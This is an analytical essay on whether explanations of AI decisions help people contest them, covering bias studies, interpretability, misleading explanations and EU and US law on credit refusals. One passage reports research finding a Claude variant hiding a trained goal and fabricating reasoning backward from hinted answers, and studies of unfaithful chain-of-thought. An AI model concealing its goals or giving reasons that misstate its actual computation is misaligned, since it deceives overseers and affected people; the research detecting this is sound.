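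Such effects were small, the loan applications were synthetic, and about a third of the detected biases had confidence intervals that included zero. The model often did cite a factor that made a difference. But the researchers also counted a factor as cited when the model mentioned it only to say that it did not matter, so a citation does not always mean that the model acknowledged the factor's influence.

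Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in hiring. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal the difference.

Asking a model for reasons may affect its decision. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on 4,100 résumés set in Singapore, with names removed but languages and hobbies left in. The models favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and prompting them for explanations may have amplified the bias. An employer that adds a written explanation to satisfy applicants would therefore need to retest the decisions.

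### A proposal to stop explaining

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a February position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), treats problems like these as signs that the field has the wrong goal. Its many contributors come from computer science, statistics, psychology and philosophy. They list 13 problems with explaining complex models after the fact, of which four are symptoms and nine are underlying causes.

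They argue that explanations have mostly helped developers, although they were meant for end users, and that explanations serve people with little education or digital experience worst. They cite a review of 34 XAI systems, most of which gave shallow explanations. But the paper treats users' trust as the main purpose of XAI, so much of its evidence does not show whether explanations help anyone overturn a decision.

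One cause is a conflict between depth and simplicity, which Vredenburgh also noticed. For example, Lindsey and colleagues had to simplify their attribution graphs heavily before anyone else could read them. But a claimant does not need a complete account. "The model approves your claim if we delete the sentence about your religion" is short, and someone can check whether it is true.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue, much as Rudin does, that a perfect explanation would leave no need for a black box. They add that if the explanation is a second, imperfect model, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. This second step is weaker, because people can test a partial explanation against the original model without building another one, as the researchers did when they swapped Texas for California.

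Afroogh and colleagues would instead have experts verify a system's outputs. Like London, they point to medicines that work for reasons nobody fully understands. They would keep the study of internals mainly for developers, who need it to find faults. They think explanation will become harder still as companies link several LLMs that choose which tools to use and in what order, and they recommend tamper-resistant records of what each one did.

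Verification suits benefits claims fairly well, because a trained caseworker can check the recommendation against the entitlement rules without looking inside the model. It suits hiring less well, for the reason Robbins gives. Who employs the expert also matters, since a patient usually has a doctor she trusts, while a claimant may have only the office that refused her to turn to.

### Experts acting for affected people

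Defenders of interpretability can answer that a claimant doesn't need to read an attribution graph herself, just as a patient doesn't need to read her own X-ray. Experts could examine the model's internals for her, and they have had some successes. Anthropic's researchers found features for a hidden goal inside a version of Claude that had been trained to pursue that goal and tended not to reveal it when asked. They also found Claude working backwards from a hinted answer to make up steps that led to it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* applies circuit tracing to selected parts of a model's reasoning to detect mismatches between the stated reasoning and the internal computation.

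Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that such work can benefit applicants. Instructions not to discriminate had failed once they made the hiring task realistic, so they changed the models' activations instead. They averaged the activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and used the difference between the averages r₊ and r₋ to find a direction u that represents race. The neutral point on that direction lies halfway between the groups:

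b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

Here ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r extends along u. While the model reads a résumé, the method sets each activation's component along this direction to b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This reduced the gap in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case, and typically to under 1%. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for some models and by up to 3.7% for others.

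An applicant benefits from this change without knowing about it, which is a strong reply to critics who say internals are useless to her. But the employer or provider has to choose to make the change, and someone has to know in advance which characteristic to neutralise. The change also does not tell a rejected applicant why she was rejected. An expert could perhaps run her application with and without it and present a different result as evidence, but the study measured average interview rates, not individual complaints.

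### What a convincing demonstration would look like

To show that information about a model's internals helps people contest decisions, researchers would have to study its use in appeals. They could build several versions of an LLM that assesses benefit claims and give some of them a known fault, such as penalising foreign names or ignoring one kind of medical evidence. Welfare advisers would be randomly assigned to three groups and would appeal against refusals before a panel that did not know which group each adviser was in.

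All three groups of advisers would get the claimant's file and the model's written reasons. The second group would also see the results of changing details of the claim and running it again. The third would get those results plus a report from experts who had examined the model's internals. The internals would have helped if the third group won more appeals against wrongful refusals than the second, without also winning more appeals against justified ones.

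The trial must include the second group for comparison, because Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden factors without access to internals. The claims should be as long as real ones, and the researchers should report what each expert examination cost. They should also repeat the trial after replacing the model, to find out how much of the experts' work they would have to redo.

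## What people do with the explanations they receive

### Accurate facts about a discriminatory model

An explanation can mislead readers about a model even if every statement in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a deliberately crude example. They used records of 20,000 people who took the bar exam in the 1990s. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

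The experiment recruited 83 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the university where computer scientists had developed the model. Some also saw accuracy figures. Others saw those figures, charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that it predicted every Black man would fail.

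The people who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. They were also more satisfied with the explanation than either other group, and trusted the model more than the people who saw the least.

Ratings of fairness changed less than the paper's introduction suggests. On a seven-point scale, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness across race 3.9 on average, and the other two groups both rated it 4.8. The groups' ratings of gender bias, bias in general and the model's ethics did not differ significantly. But each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

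Only three of the 83 participants even partly identified what drove the model's predictions, and nobody got it completely right. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. A refused loan applicant would find it even harder to work out what drove the model, because she sees only one decision, while the participants saw eight.

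The term "trust junk", from earlier work on data visualisation, describes material that increases trust without helping anyone judge the model. Martens and colleagues similarly call an explanation irrelevant if it lists every feature when most had no effect on the decision. A company can use such material to get some of the benefits of fairwashing without inventing a false rule.

Nobody in the experiment received a useful explanation, so it does not show that explanations in general mislead people. A single sentence saying that the model would have passed this candidate if he had been white might have changed many participants' minds.

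### When explanations expose discrimination

*Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun, 2025) examines how reliable explanations are for detecting discrimination. In other experiments, their reliability depends on how openly they mention discrimination.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), about 200 people judged a hiring decision by an AI system. Some read an explanation based on the applicant's gender, some read one based on experience, and some read none. People who read the gender explanation rated the decision as much more unfair, and the differences between the groups accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. The researchers ran this test only to check that their scenarios worked before they studied blame. They also note that a real employer would avoid giving the gender explanation because that would mean admitting to something illegal.

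*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares models that use a protected characteristic directly with models that use a proxy for it, such as a hobby or an employment gap that is more common among women. Real models are more likely to use a proxy. Explanations helped people detect bias when the model used the protected characteristic, but not when it used a proxy. They also tended to make people agree more with the model's biases. So explanations seem to help most with the kind of discrimination that is easiest to find by other means.

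*Explaining Models* (2019) reports a more encouraging result. Participants rated the fairness of a model's predictions about reoffending, including cases where the model had a racially disparate impact. Their ratings of these cases differed more from the rest when they saw a local explanation, which covers one case, than when they saw a global explanation of the whole model. The difference was largest for explanations that describe which changes would have altered the prediction. This supports giving people individual explanations, since a general description of a model is less likely to reveal a problem in a particular case.

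When a model is unfair, a low fairness rating can be a sign that an explanation worked. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, argue that explanations should lead people to consider a system fair if and only if it is fair. They cite one experiment in which explanations helped people understand a biased distribution, and perceived fairness fell. In another, explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario suggested that the model was unfair. A company that measured only whether its customers felt fairly treated would count the first result as a failure and the second as a success.

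### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Someone could also deliberately exploit the fluency of large language models. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) imagine an attacker who can change how an explanation presents the model's answer, but not the question, the model or the answer itself. More than 200 participants saw correct answers with ordinary explanations and incorrect answers with explanations designed to persuade. They reported nearly the same level of trust in both. Most based their trust on the explanation rather than on the underlying facts or their view of the AI system.

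The researchers varied the explanations' type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. The most effective misleading explanations read like an expert's, combining citations or statistics with a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. Trust fell sharply when the style did not fit the subject. People were easier to mislead on harder questions, and easier to mislead in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI were the most susceptible.

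Persuasive wording may not fully explain this. Someone who can't answer a difficult medical question might trust any sensible explanation of a wrong answer. Either way, the result is worrying because it means people could not use the explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' trust depended mostly on the explanation in front of them, but they learned somewhat from experience. Their trust gradually fell when they repeatedly noticed misleading explanations and recovered after a run of honest ones. Someone who receives a single refusal letter cannot learn this way.

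Fan and colleagues are mainly concerned with attackers who, for example, intercept an explanation and rewrite it. A company that writes its own refusal letters doesn't need to intercept them, because it already controls the wording. That control matters for Górski's proposal to let language models write justifications, because applicants probably could not tell a valid justification from one that only sounds expert.

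### What technical training changes

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason for caution about expecting people with technical training to protect laypeople from being misled. The study compared 96 American students on a university AI course with 83 people recruited through Mechanical Turk who had no knowledge of AI.

The participants imagined they were stranded on another planet while three robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in what they displayed. One gave reasons in everyday language, another announced each move ("I will stand still"), and the third showed a column of unlabelled numbers, like the robot in Ehsan and Riedl's example of an explainability pitfall. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was and did not indicate why one was better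 than another.

Overall, participants preferred the robot that gave reasons, but the groups differed over the one that announced its moves and the one that showed numbers. The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand but more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, even though they did not know what the numbers meant. People without AI knowledge preferred the announcements to the numbers on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three robots. Some of them thought the robot with numbers was intelligent because they could not understand the numbers.

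Training helped a small minority of the students work out that each number stood for a move and that the robot chose the move with the highest value. The others had learned that numbers are useful but could not use these. A bank's technical staff could likewise assume that a page of SHAP scores is useful without being able to use it.

However, the scenario was very different from an audit. Undergraduates ranked fictional robots after watching six short videos, while a professional auditor can ask for labels, run tests and consult colleagues. The study shows that technical training does not remove the temptation to trust numbers, but it does not show how often auditors give in to that temptation.

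### People on the receiving end

Participants in most of these experiments judged decisions about somebody else. Studies of people affected by a decision usually ask them how fair it seems. Researchers divide perceived fairness into informational fairness (whether people received adequate information), procedural fairness (whether the process was fair) and distributive fairness (whether the outcome was fair).

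*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested the separate effects of explanations, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision, which companies often offer together. The study presented 267 participants with a loan scenario. Explanations improved perceptions of informational fairness, and the ability to contest the decision improved perceptions of procedural fairness. Both perceptions contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

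People did not treat an explanation as a substitute for an appeal, so a bank that offers only one addresses only part of the complaint. The result for human oversight is harder to interpret. Telling people that an employee oversees the system may not reassure them, but an employee who reviews their case could still correct a mistake.

The outcome of a decision strongly influences how people respond to an explanation of it. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which people judged fairness mainly by whether the decision was favourable, and tended to consider unfavourable decisions unfair whatever the explanation. Refused applicants may still want different information from successful ones. According to *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), counterfactuals were unpopular except after a negative outcome, such as a refused loan. People were also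 willing to accept some complexity, so a bank cannot assume that applicants always want the shortest explanation.

People do not necessarily judge automated decisions less favorably than human ones. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl compared the two, both with explanations, in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*. Deck and colleagues report that in some studies of this kind, people considered the automated system's explanations more informative and trustworthy. Another study found that explanations had no effect on informational fairness.

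Interviews give a better idea of what people would need to challenge a decision. Yurrita and colleagues spoke to 21 people with experience of renting out their homes and widely varying knowledge of AI. The participants wanted help from other people in making sense of the decision, support while contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A better chart of the model's features would not meet most of these needs. The need for clarity about responsibility also relates to Lima and colleagues' worry that explanations can shift blame onto the wrong party.

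Sunny (2025), in *Trust in Transparency*, let seven people submit simulated loan applications to an AI system that explained some of its decisions but not others. One participant discovered that the system accepted an income of 30,000 but rejected 25,000, and complained that an explanation "didn't reflect what the system actually did". The participants were the researcher's neighbours and acquaintances, so the study is weak evidence about applicants in general. But it does suggest that people might catch a false explanation by changing the inputs and trying again. A real applicant can seldom do this, because she has only one true income and may not be able to apply repeatedly.

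### Which claims about fairness have support

Researchers have promised much more for explanations than these experiments show. Deck and colleagues analysed 175 articles, mostly found through a search in September 2022, and grouped their claims about XAI and fairness into seven types. Some claims concern formal fairness, which requires a system to meet a mathematical standard such as equal approval rates for two groups. The table summarises the survey's assessment of each claim.

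| Claimed benefit of XAI | How well the claim holds up |
|---|---|
| It makes AI fairer in general | The claim is too vague. People can understand a model completely and still consider it unfair. |
| It lets people report on formal fairness | It can show that a model uses gender or race, but this does not establish whether groups receive equal results. |
| It reveals the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about fairness and causes, which researchers often leave unstated. |
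| It helps people reduce unfairness | Methods exist, but making a model ignore group differences can harm the group they are meant to protect. |
| It informs people's judgement of fairness | Some explanations help in some settings. Nobody has adequately tested the main proposals for affected people in practice. |
| It makes decisions seem fairer | There is some evidence for informational fairness. Results for procedure and outcome are mostly inconclusive. |
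| It lets people apply their own idea of fairness | Practical benefits appear limited, and people may rely on the AI too much or too little. |

An explanation showing that a model uses race or gender is a reason to ask questions, but it is not always proof of discrimination. Suppose that richer applicants to a college can pay for coaching and retake the entrance test. The same score then means something different for applicants from different groups, and a model that ignores group membership could underestimate the poorer ones.

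The results in the sixth row may be mixed because people tend to appreciate the extra information an explanation gives them, but that information can also reveal something about the process that they find unfair. An average rating combines both effects, so it could stay the same even if the explanation changed many people's minds.

One study in the survey proposes measuring an explanation's "denunciatory power", its capacity to reveal an unfair incident. In its experiment, the explanation with the least of this power attracted the least negative feedback, which gave system providers an incentive to choose it. Similarly, Correll and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with the explanation that most often led them to follow the model's mistakes, so a company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction would have chosen that one.

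### From reading an explanation to winning a challenge

Trust is the easiest effect of an explanation to measure, since researchers can ask people about it. It is also the least useful for accountability, because people can trust an unfair system. Understanding is more useful, but people who say they understand may be mistaken, so researchers need to test them. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) tested 103 people, who played the part of a rejected loan applicant and answered factual questions about the decision. One group could also search the web for answers, as a real applicant might.

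A reader who understands an explanation can detect an error only by comparing the explanation with something else, such as her own records or other people's results. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) describes a follow-up study with 400 people in which a system refuses credit only because the applicant is female. The study would measure participants' perceptions and test whether explanations help them detect the discrimination.

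Researchers have hardly studied successful challenges to algorithmic decisions. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, observes that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves. She proposes studying them in connection with people's right to contest a decision, and would have them include an organisation's reasons for developing and deploying the system. None of the experiments in this section measured how many people used an explanation to get a decision reversed.

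Researchers have also paid little attention to ordinary people. Sunny cites a review of nearly 400 XAI papers in which only 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those, or about 20 papers, focused on people who were not experts in the field.

Small samples make the available results less certain. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority planned an experiment on how to explain AI's role in credit decisions, and calculated that it needed 2,215 people in each of four groups, or 8,860 in total, to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. With 28 people in each group, a similar comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than 30 points. (Correll and colleagues' agreement figures are more precise because each participant made eight judgements.) Small studies can therefore detect large effects, but finding no effect in a small study is much weaker evidence that none exists.

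Real applicants may respond to explanations differently from participants in these experiments. People who take part in online studies for a small payment have little reason to read carefully, whereas someone who needs a loan may study her letter for an hour and show it to an adviser. That could make real applicants harder to mislead. But they may also be worried or short of time, and they cannot see how the bank treated other people. If they have less formal education than the participants, Fan and colleagues' results suggest that they might be more vulnerable. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does. True but irrelevant facts can make people agree with a discriminatory model, but the increase of 13 percentage points may not apply to a bank's customers.

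Banks could provide better evidence without asking anyone to imagine being refused. A lender that already sends thousands of refusals could randomly assign refused applicants to different versions of the letter. It could then count how many in each group asked for a review, corrected a mistake in their records or had the decision reversed. The FCA planned to count people as unsuccessful if they saw the material but did not finish responding. A lender should likewise count everyone who received a letter, since some applicants will stop reading before they reach the instructions for complaining.

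## What the law entitles an affected person to know

A lender that can decide what to put in a refusal letter may put in very little, and how much more an applicant can demand depends on the law. The leading case in Europe is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out what people may learn about automated decisions. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, indicated that she was not creditworthy. The customer, whom the court documents call CK, wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

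### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions mainly in two articles. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

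Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, which guides courts but does not bind organisations. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, still expected the GDPR to create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the binding articles required only a general description of how a system works, which an organisation could write before making any decisions. Selbst and Powles (2017) answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

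On the narrow reading, the agency could have sent CK the same leaflet as everyone else, whereas the broad reading required it to tell her enough about her own score to challenge it.

A credit agency could also deny that it had made the decision because it only supplied a score, while the company that used the score could say that it did not know the formula. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Without that ruling, CK might have had no company to ask for an explanation.

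### The procedure and principles actually applied

CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that giving her so little information broke the GDPR.

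The ruling was final, but the agency gave CK no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so because it thought the agency had already complied. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

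The Viennese court had good reason to want the agency's explanation checked, because it seemed to describe a different calculation from the one behind the refusal. According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused because an assessment found that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. It compared the translations of "meaningful", some of which are closer to "useful", "relevant" or "important", and decided that the information should be all of these as well as easy to understand. Its main argument was that the right exists so that people can give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't properly do unless they understand the reasons for it. An organisation must therefore explain "the procedure and principles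 actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. If Dun & Bradstreet had used one calculation for the phone company and described another to CK, it had to explain the difference.

The court did not adopt the expert's list. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. But an organisation must still explain a complicated system. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

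The words "actually applied" mainly address the problems of faithfulness discussed earlier. They rule out a rule list that merely imitates the model, and a refusal letter that cites savings when the model used a postcode. They do less to prevent explanations that are true but of little use. A bank could tell an applicant that she would have received the loan with $14,000 in her account, and nothing in the ruling clearly requires it to add the tested limits that explanation cards provide. The ruling also covers how an organisation used someone's data, but not whether it had a good reason to. CK might learn that her address lowered her score without learning why an address should count. Supporters of justifiable AI want organisations to defend such choices.

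The Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the court does not decide the dispute itself. The case went back to Vienna for the court there to decide what the agency had to tell CK, more than five years after she had won a final order.

### Trade secrets, other people's data and gaming

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a country may not decide this in advance. An organisation that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data.

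Under this procedure, a company can keep its formula secret from competitors without keeping it secret from everyone, a distinction companies often don't make. A judge can compare the explanation given to CK with the real formula without letting a rival agency see it. However, CK has to trust the judge's check, and the judge may need an expert to carry it out. The procedure also helps only people whose cases reach an authority or a court.

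How much an explanation reveals about a model depends on the model's complexity. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of ten factors. The formula has ten weights and a constant, so a rival could work it out from the complete records and exact scores of 11 sufficiently different people. CK has only her own record and score, but if the agency told her exactly how much her score would change with each factor, she could work out the formula from one letter. A few explanations reveal much less about a complex model, which makes it much harder to copy but also leaves applicants knowing little about it. Companies with simple models therefore have a stronger argument for secrecy, although a simple formula is usually worth less to a rival because it is easier to develop independently.

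Companies also argue that people who know the rules will game them. This is a reasonable worry about features that are easy to fake, such as the GitHub activity in König and colleagues' example, but a much weaker one about income that a bank verifies. An applicant who pays off a debt because the bank told her to is not cheating. EU lawmakers accepted the argument for fraud detection. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but leaves out software that detects financial fraud, so an applicant blocked by a bank's fraud detection system cannot use the Act's right to an explanation, even if the system was wrong.

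Other people's privacy is a good reason to withhold their scores from CK, but not to avoid testing for discrimination. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data afterwards and may not share it. The amendment does not create a new duty to test for bias.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

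Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that people often follow a computer's recommendation blindly, and that some do so to reduce their own responsibility. European guidance already required the employee to have the training and authority to override the recommendation. But many lawyers thought a genuine review of each case took the decision outside Article 22, even if the reviewer tended to defer to the machine.

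Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover more of these cases. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, school admissions, public benefits, and life and health insurance. Article 86 excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, which are also listed there. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

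In a detailed legal opinion published by Austria's social ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe Article 86 as the AI Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The Act is mostly product safety law, and the European Parliament added the article late in the process. They think the SCHUFA ruling has since removed much of the need for Article 86, but that it still covers any use of a system that could substantially influence a decision. Since the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, CK would still have to use the GDPR against the credit agency. Article 86 could help her more against a company whose staff had considered the score alongside other information.

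The deployer often buys the system from someone else, so it may not know enough to explain a decision. Article 13 of the Act is meant to help by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions for use. An applicant has no claim against the provider under Article 86, so if the instructions are poor, the explanation she gets from the deployer is likely to be poor too.

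### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The amended Article 113, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III. Those sections include Article 13, but no amendment postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

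On the face of it, then, people have been able to use Article 86 since August. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that all remaining provisions the new regulation had not postponed still applied from August 2. But lawyers have paid Article 86 little attention. Neither Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* nor Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) mentions it among the rules that took effect that day.

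Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in a postponed section. If an applicant relied on Article 86 today, the bank could argue that no such system legally exists until December 2027. The applicant could answer that the bank's system is plainly on the Annex III list, and that lawmakers would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it.

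The second reply is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect in December 2027 only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. The article makes an exception for the Act's prohibitions but not for Article 86. A literal reading would therefore exclude all current credit models for now, and many of them for years. Public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes the treatment of older systems as a structural gap in the law. Until a court decides otherwise, an applicant refused credit would be unwise to depend on Article 86 alone.

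She may not even know she could use it. Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support a decision about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the delay, expected many people to learn of the system's use only through this notice. This requirement has also been postponed.

The GDPR rights are more secure, although they may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate regulation. The draft would let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A bank might try to use this change against an applicant collecting evidence for a lawsuit, but the Court of Justice has held that helping people contest decisions is the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h). The draft would also clarify that a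 company can rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. According to Kowalski, the European Parliament was still considering the draft in mid-August 2026, so Articles 15 and 22 remain as they were when CK won her case. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### The American refusal notice

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse a credit application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender does this in an adverse-action notice. The requirement applies whether an employee or a model made the decision, so American courts do not have to ask how much a human was involved.

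The notice can be very short. The official commentary on the rules advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short or why it matters. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the company to name the agency that supplied it and to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. An American phone company that refused CK because of such a report would have had to tell her this without her having to sue.

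In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises many lenders, warned that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The duty to give reasons would remain even if the agency withdrew its guidance, because it comes from a statute, which only Congress can repeal.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
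|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Those based solely on automated processing, including scores that others rely on heavily | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision | Refusals of credit, however the lender made them |
| Who explains? | The organisation responsible for the processing, such as the credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
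| What must it explain? | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
| Does the person have to ask? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but the lender must tell her that she can |
| Can she use it in December 2026? | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

The American approach reaches far more people, because few applicants would begin a legal dispute over €10 a month. But those who persist learn more under the European right. A list of four factors would not have revealed that the explanation CK received and the decision to refuse her came from different calculations.

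### From an explanation to a successful challenge

Knowing the reasons is most useful when other laws limit which reasons are acceptable. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about their finances. It forbids them to use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. An applicant who learns that a bank used her social media posts therefore has grounds for complaint without proving that the posts predicted repayment poorly. If the assessment involved automated processing, she can also demand a clear explanation and ask the lender to review its decision.

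Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person refused by an automated decision access to a human reviewer and a chance to object. But it sets no standard for the reviewer to apply, and the reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision.

Wendehorst and Dorffner find that a person refused a loan in Austria would have difficulty getting a remedy. If the bank ignores her request for an explanation under Article 86, she can sue for one. To get damages as well, she must show that the bank broke its duty, that this stopped her from challenging the decision effectively, and that the challenge would have succeeded. She cannot use the free or inexpensive conciliation service for bank customers, because it handles only disputes between parties to a contract, and the bank refused to give her one. Someone who received a loan on bad terms could use it.

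If she sues over the refusal itself, they see good arguments for making the bank prove that a lawful assessment would also have led to a refusal, but they still expect such cases to be laborious and often unsuccessful. People who deal with a public authority may instead be unable to appeal, because an authority that simply fails to explain has issued no decision to appeal against.

A deployer that fails to tell people it uses a high-risk system will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the Act sets no such fine for refusing to explain a decision. Member states must still provide some effective penalty. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can fine a company for breaking Article 86 if it develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. This would cover an AI company that screened job applicants with its own system and refused to explain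 the results. Most banks and employers buy their systems from others, so this power will rarely apply to them.

Edwards and Veale predicted some of these difficulties in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people a right that they mostly lack the time and expertise to use. They expected more from other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification, which do not depend on individual complaints. CK's persistence supports their point about effort, but her individual complaint also produced an interpretation that binds courts throughout the EU, and later applicants can rely on it without repeating most of her work.

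Some of that work was necessary because the legislation was vague. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the United States and Britain and found that they often relied on coarse notions of what an explanation is. It recommended that regulators define explanations more clearly and decide who is accountable for providing them. The phrase "the procedure and principles actually applied" is a partial definition, and national courts will have to decide how much detail it requires for each kind of system.

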